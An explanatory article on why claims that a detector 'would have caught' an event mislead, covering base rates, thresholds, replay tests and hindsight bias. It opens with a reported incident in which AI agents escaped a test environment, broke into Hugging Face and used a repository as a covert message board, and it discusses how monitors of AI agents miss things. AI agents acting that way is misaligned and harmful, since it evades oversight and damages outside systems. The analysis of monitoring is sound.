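# Hindsight claims about detectors and the base-rate problem in anomaly monitoring

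## What it means to say a detector would have caught something

After a security breach, a crime or a missed diagnosis, people often say that a particular alarm system would have caught it. This is a hindsight claim, made once the outcome is known and usually about a system that was not in use at the time or whose alarms had no effect. Such systems monitor computer networks, bank transfers, job applicants, patients and, increasingly, AI programs. The events they look for are rare, while harmless activity is common, so a system that catches one famous event may still be of little use the rest of the time.

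A recent example comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026, some of its AI agents (language models that work through a task on their own, using tools such as a command line) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that the monitoring system it has since deployed "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Three outside researchers also studied the agents' behaviour, but checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

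Even if the detector would have sounded an alarm, that matters only if the staff would have stopped the agents in response. The system must also not have raised so many false alarms that the staff no longer read its alerts. Neither condition follows from the fact that an alarm would have sounded.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector is any rule, model or procedure that reads records of activity and raises an alarm on some of them. The records may be lines in a server log, card payments or X-ray images. In computer security the usual term is intrusion detection. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as monitoring the events in a system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. The word "possible" matters because a detector may respond to a mistake just as it would to the first step of an attack.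 In one of the bulletin's examples, a user mistypes an address and accidentally tries to connect to a machine without authorisation.

Most detectors give each case a numerical score for how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm if the score is above a set threshold. This is true even of a simple rule, such as one that raises an alarm on more than five failed logins in a minute. Its score is the number of failed logins in that minute, and its threshold is five.

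Choosing a detector's threshold means trading missed attacks against false alarms. Young, in *Intrusion Detection*, a computer science lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that it is easy to build a system that detects all attacks, and equally easy to build one that never reports legitimate behaviour, but hard to build one that does both. Every practical threshold lies between one so low that everything raises an alarm, including every attack, and one so high that nothing does, so there are no false alarms.

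A hindsight claim is incomplete without the detector's alarm threshold. A detector that raises an alarm on everything would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion and every other intrusion on record, but its constant false alarms would make it useless.

### Known patterns, unusual activity and AI monitors

Detectors also differ in what raises their scores. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes two strategies from the field's early years.

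In signature detection, someone decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable and writes a pattern that identifies it. NIST's glossary of security terms gives as examples a binary string in a virus and a particular set of keystrokes that an intruder uses to get into a system. Signature detectors find known attacks quickly and efficiently, but they have difficulty with attacks that nobody has described yet, and their owners must keep updating the patterns. A claim that such a detector would have caught an attack therefore depends on when the signature was written, since almost anyone can write a pattern that fits an attack after reading the report on it.

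An anomaly detector models normal activity and treats departures from it as suspect. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer et al., 2022) describes this as comparing network traffic with a benign baseline. This approach may find new attacks, as well as employees who abuse their legitimate access in ways that no written policy covers. But unusual activity is often harmless, as when an accountant logs in at three in the morning before a filing deadline. Axelsson noted that an attacker can also gradually train a self-learning system to treat his activities as normal. Researchers proposed combining signatures with anomaly detection as early as 1988 to cover the gaps in each.

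A newer type of detector is an AI model that reads the records of an AI agent. Any detector that watches AI agents is called a monitor. The model usually reads a session, which is one complete run of an agent on a task, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Developers tell the model what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and it judges whether the session contains any. The misbehaviour may be sabotage, where an agent deliberately damages the work, systems or safeguards it has access to, or scheming, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and hides the fact.

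Many current models write out a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate steps, before they act or answer, so a monitor can read the agent's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. As with a signature detector, someone describes the bad behaviour beforehand, but the description is in ordinary language, and the monitoring model can apply it to cases its author never imagined.

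When a monitor is a language model following written instructions, its verdicts depend on the wording of those instructions and on which model is used. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to find cheating by AI models during tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on examples of cheating they had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. They still treat the resulting counts as lower bounds. A claim that "the monitor" would have caught something doesn't specify which of these versions is meant.

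### Reading the two-by-two table

With any detector, each case is either real or harmless, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays quiet, so there are four possible combinations. In Young's figures, 1% of connections to a network are attacks, and the detector raises an alarm on 90% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless connections. The following table shows the results for 1,000 connections.

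| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Four quantities can be read from it:

- The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- The detection rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm: 9 of 10, or 90%. Other fields know it as recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate.
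- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 99 of 990, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 9 of 108, or about 8%. Axelsson's term for it is the Bayesian detection rate.

The detection rate and precision are easy to confuse because both start from the same nine detected attacks. The detection rate divides them by the number of attacks, and precision divides them by the number of alarms. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate precision from the detection rate, the base rate and the false positive rate. Hindsight claims concern the attacks, in the top row of the table, while the people who answer the alarms deal with everything in the left-hand column.

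A detector with a 10% false positive rate flags one in ten harmless cases, but someone who hears the figure may conclude that one in ten alarms is false. In the table, 99 of 108 alarms are false, or about 92%. The terminology adds to the confusion. Young uses "false positive" for a flagged connection that turns out to be harmless and asks how probable that is, and he reserves "precise" for a system that never reports legitimate behaviour. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret a company's false positive figure.

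Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is even less helpful. Here it is 900 of 1,000, or 90%. A detector that never raised an alarm would get all 990 harmless connections right and score 99%.

The table also illustrates how lowering the threshold adds false alarms. The one missed attack scored below the threshold. Suppose that 200 of the 891 harmless connections that raised no alarm scored higher than this attack. To catch it, the operators would have to lower the threshold past all 200, and the number of alarms would rise from 108 to 309, ten of them real. The detection rate would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to about 3%. If the missed attack made the news, someone could truthfully say that a slightly more sensitive setting would have caught it, without mentioning the 200 extra false alarms per thousand connections.

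All these figures also depend on what counts as a case. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and misuses a password in one of them. This is one real case out of one if we count sessions, but one out of 200 if we count tool calls. A reported false positive rate of 1% could mean about two false alarms in this session alone if the rate is per tool call, or one false alarm in every hundred harmless sessions if it is per session.

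### The five assumptions behind a hindsight claim

Someone who says a detector would have caught an event, and means that this would have made a difference, assumes five things.

1. The detector was running where the event took place, with access to the relevant records. OpenAI's statement is open about this, since it begins with an "if". Before the incident, by OpenAI's own account, its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than on research workloads.

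2. The detector would have raised an alarm on the event. This has to hold for the version and the threshold that would have been in use on the day, and not only for settings that someone picked after studying the event.

3. Someone would have looked at the alarm. Every organisation has an alarm budget, the number of alarms that its reviewers can properly examine in a given time. If the staff in the example above can examine 50 of the 108 alarms and pick them at random, any given attack that raised an alarm has slightly less than an even chance of getting a look.

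4. That person would have judged the alarm to be real. Axelsson recalls an old piece of advice from the world of electronic burglar alarms: an intruder should try to get past the alarm during normal working operations, because the guards hear so many false alarms then that they are more likely to be lax about a true one.

5. The response would have come in time, and would have worked. An intrusion detection system is reactive, as Young notes, in that the attack has already begun when the system acts. NIST accordingly distinguishes detection systems from prevention systems, which can also attempt to stop an incident themselves. Where there is only a detector, everything after the alarm depends on people who have the authority and the means to intervene.

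All five have to hold, because the event will not be stopped if any one fails. The later ones can fail even when the detector works. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool at OpenAI flagged a port sweep, which is a search through a network for open points of entry. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using a software repository as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The detector had caught something in the ordinary sense of the word, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

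### How far a replay test goes

The usual evidence for a hindsight claim is a replay test: someone runs the detector over the stored records of a past event and sees whether it raises an alarm. OpenAI did this with its auto-review system, a model that checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect if they require elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. (This is a different detector from the one in the opening example.)

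Replaying the records of a real attack through a detector is worthwhile because a detector that raises no alarm has failed at its central task, and it is better to learn this before the next attack. But the replay shows only whether the detector would have raised an alarm. It cannot show whether anyone would have installed the detector in the right place, read the alarm, believed it and acted on it, because these depend on the organisation. If the tester feeds in the records in their original order, the replay can also show when the alarm would have come, and therefore how much time the staff would have had to respond.

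A replay test also provides no information about alarms on ordinary days. It adds one case to the top row of the table, where the real attacks are, and leaves the bottom row empty. One case is very little even for estimating the detection rate, which Axelsson defines as what one obtains by testing a detector on a set of scenarios known to be intrusive. The false positive rate requires a corresponding test on harmless activity.

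That second test matters because two detectors can catch the same attacks and still differ widely in precision. If both catch nine of the ten attacks in the example, but one raises 99 false alarms per thousand connections and the other raises one, their precision is 8% and 90% respectively. Replaying an attack that both catch would not reveal this difference. Someone has to run each detector over ordinary traffic, with the threshold unchanged, and count the false alarms.

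Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the European think tank cep, applies this point to AI agents. He argues that being able to detect misbehaviour in a single agent's run is not the same as having alerts that work in practice across millions of runs. He is right, and this is the main gap in any claim that rests on a replay. He also concludes that monitoring agents' reasoning offers little practical protection, but that stronger claim needs its own evidence. An empty bottom row means that the number of false alarms is unknown, so it could still be small.

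## Why most alarms are false when the event is rare

Whether a false positive rate is low enough depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector catches every attack and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If one case in a hundred is an attack, about nine in ten alarms are real. If one case in a million is an attack, the detector raises about a thousand false alarms for each real one. The detector is the same in both settings and would pass the same replay test.

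### Bayes' rule for alarms

Take N cases with a base rate of b, and a detector with a detection rate of d and a false positive rate of f. There are N × b real cases, and the detector raises an alarm on N × b × d of them. There are N × (1 − b) harmless cases, and it raises an alarm on N × (1 − b) × f of those. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

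precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In Young's network, b is 1%, d is 90% and f is 10%, so the share of alarms that are real is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. This matches the count of 9 real alarms out of 108.

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the ratio of real cases to harmless ones. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives:

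odds that an alarm is real = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The first factor, the prior odds, depends only on how common attacks are, and the second depends only on the detector. In Young's example the second factor is 9, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 9:99, or 1:11. That is a large increase, but the alarm is still probably false.

Real alarms outnumber false ones only if the false positive rate f is smaller than d × b / (1 − b), where d is the share of attacks the detector catches and b is the base rate. Since d is at most 1, and 1 − b is close to 1 for a rare event, most alarms are false, as a working rule, once the false positive rate is higher than the base rate, however good the detector is at catching attacks. If the false positive rate is ten times the base rate, at most about one alarm in eleven is real. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp,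 Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where real and false alarms are almost equal in number. A detector catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and there is one attack for every hundred harmless cases. It raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones.

Such results surprise most people because they look at the detector's error rates and forget the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

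Security researchers have known about the base-rate problem for decades, but they still make mistakes because of it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that attackers type into a computer's own legitimate tools. Its developers found far more false positives than they had expected, and only later traced the surplus to the base rate. Arp and colleagues looked for the base-rate fallacy in 30 papers from leading security conferences. They rated it fully present in 10% of them, and including papers where it was partly present raises the share to at least 17%. Of the authors who answered their survey, 77% thought the fallacy was frequent in the field. These findings are compatible because the reviewers counted only papers that misread their own results. More than half of the papers relied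 at least partly on unsuitable performance measures, which can lead readers to make the mistake themselves.

### Axelsson's computer network

Axelsson worked out what the rule would require of an intrusion detector at a small, imaginary computer installation. It has a few dozen workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The computers write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Axelsson assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day and used two for the calculation. He estimated from an earlier study of intruders' traces in system logs that each attempt would affect about ten records. About 20 of the million daily records would therefore be affected by intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

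By the working rule, the false positive rate must be below 2 in 100,000 for most alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, its precision is 1.4 / (1.4 + 1), or 58%.

Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The table below extends his calculation to other false positive rates.

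| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if it catches all intrusions | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% always adds less than ten percentage points to precision, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 adds about 50. Axelsson therefore concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than its ability to recognise intrusions. A successful replay test is evidence only about the detection rate, which affects precision much less when the event is rare.

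The base rate also makes a detector that rarely raises alarms look better than it is. In this installation, 99.998% of events are harmless, so nearly all the events such a detector lets through will be harmless even if it misses every attack.

Axelsson compared his required false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with three published evaluations of real detectors, using the most favorable figure wherever there was a range. Several detectors had rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so in his installation only between about one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. These included all the systems he classed as anomaly detectors. The best signature detector in a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the requirement, as did a statistical model trained on the sequences of requests that programs make to the operating system.

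These results were better than he had expected. In the first version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even detectors with predefined rules could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching half of all intrusions. By 2000 he was less certain of this for signature detectors. But he had doubts about the DARPA test, which used simulated traffic. The testers varied the attacks between the training data and the final evaluation, but he suspected that they had not varied the harmless traffic. If so, a detector with too narrow a definition of normal activity would still have done well in the test, and its false positive rate in a real network could be much higher.

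### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The same arithmetic applies to screening people. A polygraph, or lie detector, records responses such as breathing, heart rate and sweating during questioning. In the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific committee considered whether government agencies should use it to find spies among their staff. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It believed real polygraphs would be less accurate.

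Failing the test counts as an alarm. A low threshold means that the examiner needs little evidence of lying to fail someone.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 1,598 | 16% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| High | 2 | 39 | 0.4% | 4.9% |

At the low threshold, 1,606 people fail, including eight of the ten spies. At the high threshold, only 41 people fail, but eight of the spies pass. Raising the threshold makes each alarm about ten times as likely to be real, but about 95% of those who fail are still innocent. The false positive rate is above the 0.1% base rate at all three thresholds.

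At the high threshold, the polygraph is right in 9,953 of 10,000 cases. The committee's text gives 9,959, but that is the number of people who pass, including the eight spies. Although this accuracy is high, a rule of trusting everyone would be right more often, in 9,990 cases. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, had already proposed that a useful psychological test should allow more correct decisions than the base rate alone. The polygraph fails this standard at every threshold. The standard is harsh, though, because it treats a missed spy and a wrongly suspected employee as equally serious errors, and an agency that guards nuclear secrets may not.

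The committee also applied the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the low threshold, 4,800 fail, and 4,000 of those are guilty, so precision is 83%, compared with 0.5% for the employees. The detection and false positive rates are the same for both groups, so failing the test multiplies the odds of guilt by five in each, but the suspects start at 1 to 1 and the employees at 1 to 999. The National Research Council found that, across the range it examined, the base rate affected the number of false alarms per spy more than either the test's accuracy or its threshold did.

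An examiner who has done well in criminal cases may therefore do badly in screening, even while reading the charts just as well. Similarly, investigators find an alarm convincing after a security breach because they already know there was an attack and are looking at only a few machines. The person on duty during the attack had to judge the same alarm against everything else on the network.

The US Department of Energy later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. With the same test, screening a tenth as many people produces about a tenth as many false alarms, but precision improves only if spies are more common among the people still screened. That is plausible if those people hold the most sensitive posts, where a foreign government would most like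 to have a spy, but it is an assumption about spies, and the polygraph itself is no more accurate than before.

### What counts as one case

Axelsson's required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is per event of ten records, and it would be different for another unit, such as a single record, a session, a user or a day. If a supplier quotes the same rate per record, the installation has about ten false alarms a day instead of one. A detector that flags every record of both intrusions raises 20 real alarms, so its precision by record is still 67%. But the security officer has to investigate up to twelve separate incidents, only two of which are intrusions, so precision by incident can be as low as 17%.

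A large unit can be just as misleading. Axelsson's installation has intrusions every day, so the base rate per day is 100%. A detector that raised one alarm a day at random would be useless, even though every alarm would correctly indicate that there was an intrusion that day.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) gives a more realistic example, based on the amount of data that entered one large network in 2011. The network received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks send data) an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, which Erbacher considers close to the best reported results, it produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst can examine 12 alarms an hour, examining them all would take nearly 37,000 analysts working at the same time.

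An organisation would not have analysts review every packet separately, because one harmless file transfer may consist of thousands of packets, and if the detector flags them all, an analyst can dismiss them together. Erbacher acknowledges that counting by session makes the problem less severe, and he suggests merging duplicate alerts. The 443,000 figure is therefore best read as a warning about packet-level rates, not a forecast of workload. His comparison over time is more worrying. He estimates that over nearly twenty years, false positive rates for detectors that do not use signatures fell at most tenfold, while the amount of data grew by more than that. Axelsson had predicted something like this in 2000, writing that faster computers would produce more records and that intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same rate.

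Researchers have no agreed unit for comparing detectors. The DARPA test had 66,000 events a day, and Axelsson had to rescale its results to his 100,000, although he suspected that its events were larger than his. He called the question of how much data a detector must examine before we can say it has missed an intrusion the unit of analysis problem. An attack that lasts a week may count as one missed case or thousands, depending on the unit.

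Two papers that use the same unit may still measure different things. Erbacher found papers that defined the "false alarm rate" as the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, others that defined it as the share of alarms that are false, and several that used the share of attacks the detector missed. One survey compared detection rates from three papers side by side, although each paper had calculated them differently.

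### Repeated looks

A detector that rarely errs on a single case may err often on a long series of them. If it has a false positive rate of f on each look, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n looks is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per event, Axelsson's detector has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a day with 100,000 harmless events. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of an AI agent's harmless tool calls, a harmless session of 200 calls has an 87% chance of raising at least one alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one call in 20,000.

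Data from breast cancer screening suggest that the formula can be close, even though independence is a strong assumption. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly three million examinations of about 900,000 women in the United States. With digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, 6.8% of annual examinations led to a woman without cancer being recalled for further tests. They estimated that 49.6% of women would have at least one such recall over ten years of annual screening, and the formula gives 50.6%. For ordinary digital mammography, with 8.2% false positives per examination, they estimated 56.3%, and the formula gives 57.5%.

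These averages cover large differences between people. For women in their forties, the ten-year figure for annual tomosynthesis was 31% among those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% among those with extremely dense ones. Computer users probably vary even more. An accountant who works at night every quarter may set off an anomaly detector each time, while most colleagues never do. In the extreme case, where the same people set off a false alarm at every check, the share of people affected stays at f no matter how often the detector runs.

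Whether the errors are independent makes less difference to the reviewers than one might expect, because the average number of false alarms is n × f either way. Independence affects whether the alarms concern many people or the same few. Reviewers can learn to recognise the same few, which saves time, but an attacker who steals the night-shift accountant's account is then more likely to go unnoticed, because reviewers are used to dismissing its alarms.

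### When nobody knows the base rate

One objection to these calculations is that they need a base rate, which nobody knows. Axelsson described his probabilities as subjective. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that a full accounting may require an estimate of the base rate of unknown attacks, which by definition nobody has counted. The National Research Council's committee thought base rates are never known in any kind of screening.

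The objection is partly valid against precise figures. If Axelsson's installation has one intrusion a day instead of two, which also fits his assumption, the 67% falls to 50%. With one a week, it falls to about 13%. His two-thirds figure is therefore not a property of intrusion detectors in general.

It is often possible to calculate how high the base rate would have to be for most alarms to be real, and then judge whether that rate is plausible. At the polygraph's low threshold, failing multiplies the odds by five, so the prior odds would have to be better than 1 to 5, which means more than one employee in six would have to be a spy. The committee offered a rough bound on the real figure. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and even if investigators had missed a hundred others, the base rate would be about 0.1%. That is so far below one in six that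 we can conclude most alarms are false without a precise estimate. If a detector's false positive rate is close to the plausible base rates, however, someone has to measure the base rate.

### When the misconduct is common

The argument also assumes that the event is rare, but some misconduct isn't rare. Of the first 2,000 people tested in the Energy Department's polygraph programme, 85 showed a significant response and were cleared after admitting to minor security infractions, such as leaving a secure computer on during a short absence. Some of the programme's representatives took this as proof of high accuracy, since everyone the test flagged had done something wrong.

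The National Research Council did not accept this. If the test is meant to find spies, all 85 are false positives, unless some were hiding something worse. If it is meant to find any infraction, they are true positives, but the test has probably missed many others. The committee had heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor infraction. If so, an examiner who questioned 85 randomly chosen employees just as firmly might have obtained nearly as many confessions.

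A high base rate makes most alarms real, but it also makes precision a poor test of the detector. The factor d / f shows whether an alarm is informative, and it is 1 for random selection. A company that reports high precision should therefore say what its detector was meant to detect. This applies to AI agents too, because breaking a rule to finish a task is not necessarily scheming, and the two may have very different base rates.

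### Combining several pieces of evidence

The strongest reply to the base-rate argument is that nobody has to rely on a single alarm. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds, provided its errors are independent of the earlier errors. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, a paper on medical decisions, starts from a well-known problem in which 1% of women screened have breast cancer and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, with a false positive rate of 9.6%. After one positive result, the chance of cancer is 7.8%. A second positive from an independent test with the same error rates would raise it to about 41%.

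Requiring several suspicious records before raising an alarm works well for intrusions because they usually leave several traces. Suppose that a weak detector in Axelsson's installation flags half of the records that belong to an intrusion and 1% of harmless ones. If every flagged record raises an alarm, precision is about 0.1%. Now suppose that the detector raises an alarm only when it flags at least three of the ten records in an event. If the errors are independent, it catches 95% of intrusions and its false positive rate per event drops to about 1 in 9,000. Precision rises to 14%, even though the detector's error rates on individual records are unchanged.

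But harmless activity leaves several traces too. When the accountant logs in at night, all ten records may look unusual for the same reason, and a rule that requires three suspicious records will still flag the event. Ten alarms with a common innocent cause provide little more evidence than one. How much pooling helps therefore depends on how strongly the errors are correlated in ordinary traffic, and measuring that requires data from ordinary traffic.

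Doctors often follow a positive screening result with a different, more accurate test, which helps avoid repeating the first test's mistakes. The National Research Council's committee found no such test to follow the polygraph. It saw good theoretical reasons to think that combining several screening methods would detect lies better, but it found no serious studies of such combinations. At the low threshold, the odds that an employee who fails the polygraph is a spy are still only about 1 to 200. Background checks or interviews would have to multiply those odds by 200 before the employee was as likely as not to be a spy.

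## Why a detector looks better after the event is known

Base rates explain why most alarms about a rare event are false, but not why people who have just learned of an event are so sure that a detector would have picked it out. Part of the reason is psychological, because knowing what happened changes how people interpret what came before it. The rest is statistical and comes from how a tester chooses the warning signs, the settings and the data, so it would remain even if a computer program made the whole assessment.

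### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known event was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one. At least three groups therefore received false information, so better knowledge of history could not explain a rise in their estimates.

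Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than those who had not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the perceived odds.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" got an average rating of 5.8 from those who believed that the British had won, 4.1 from those who believed that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 from those who had read no outcome. Similarly, when someone goes through server logs after a breach, an entry that would have looked routine the day before looks like the start of the attack.

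In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really didn't know, so the instruction had helped very little. In a third, students who had read the outcome predicted the answers of students who had not, and overestimated them by 8.7 points. People take on the same task when they say that the staff on duty would have recognised an alarm as real.

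Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians in its main tests, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure is reported in almost the same words, so it may come from the same sample. The pooled Brazilian effect is still in the direction Fischhoff predicted, and its confidence interval excludes zero. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. None of these studies measured it in investigators who had spent weeks on a breach at their own company.

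### Judging decisions by how they turned out

An investigator may avoid hindsight bias, accept that an alarm had only an 8% chance of being real, and still be too harsh on the person who dismissed it. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for this separate mistake in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling people the probabilities in advance.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Over seven such pairs, the average difference was 0.70.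 Seven of the eight students whom the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings also favored decisions that turned out well.

Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, supports the conclusion that outcomes affect how people judge the quality of a decision.

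Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is even closer to a hindsight claim because it concerned options that people had turned down. A man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, then learns how the gamble would have turned out. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, if a manager rejects a noisy detector and someone shows that it would have raised an alarm on a later attack, her decision will look worse than it did before, even if the detector's false alarms were a good reason to reject it.

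Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A company's board is in that position just after a breach, so it has a reason to open an inquiry. Once the inquiry has established what the analyst saw, the damage provides no further evidence about whether the analyst was right to dismiss the alarm.

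### The other warnings before Pearl Harbor

The best-known historical account of the problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the information American officials had before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias*, a later account of his research, that her book strongly influenced his research.

Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of other evidence in which officials had to find the signals. After the event, she wrote, a signal is "always crystal clear", but beforehand it has several conflicting meanings. According to an essay from the History News Network, the warnings also concerned other places, including Siberia, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal.

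An officer who raised an alarm at every warning as good as those about Hawaii would have alerted Hawaii, but also Panama and several other places. Some of those other alarms would have been correct, because Japan did attack the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. But Panama, which had the most warnings, was not attacked. Someone who reads only the warnings about Hawaii sees a clear trail to the attack but cannot tell how often no attack followed similar warnings.

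Wohlstetter concluded that plans have to work under uncertainty, because nothing can remove it. Hindsight bias makes this hard to accept, but a search of the records will also turn up warnings for a purely numerical reason.

### Searching for a sign afterwards

Suppose an organisation keeps track of 50 indicators, such as an unusual login, a large download or an employee's complaint. Each is present on 5% of days, independently of the others, and none has anything to do with attacks. After an attack, an investigator checks which of them were present the day before. The chance of finding at least one is:

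1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

On average she will find 2.5, with a 46% chance of finding three or more, which is enough for a list of missed warnings. If she looks back a whole week, she can expect about 15 of the 50 to have appeared at least once.

Combinations of indicators have the same weakness, although they seem more convincing. Any given pair coincides on only one day in 400, but there are 1,225 possible pairs, and the chance that at least one of them was present the day before the attack is 72%.

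The same search would succeed on 92% of days that were not followed by an attack. A detector that raised an alarm whenever any of the indicators was present would have a detection rate and a false positive rate of 92%, so its alarms would carry no information. If the investigator instead builds a detector from one indicator she found, it is certain to pass a replay test on this attack. It will then raise an alarm on about 18 days a year and has a 5% chance of catching the next attack, the same as its chance of raising an alarm on any other day.

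The 92% figure is correct only if the indicators are independent. If all 50 always appeared together, the chance of finding at least one would be 5%. Real indicators lie somewhere in between, but real organisations have far more than 50 of them, and an investigator can think of new ones while reading the records.

Real attacks do leave traces, so some of what an investigator finds will be genuine. Suppose that one of the 50 indicators is present before every attack. The investigator will find that one and, on average, about two and a half others that are there by chance. She can't tell them apart from this attack alone. The genuine indicator will be present again before a second attack, but each of the others has only a 5% chance of reappearing. Counting how often each indicator occurs on ordinary days would also help.

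### Settings chosen to fit the event

After an attack, a security team will often adjust its detector until it raises an alarm on the records of that attack, and then report that the improved version would have caught it. That is true, but the attack is no longer a test of the detector, because the team kept changing the detector until it passed.

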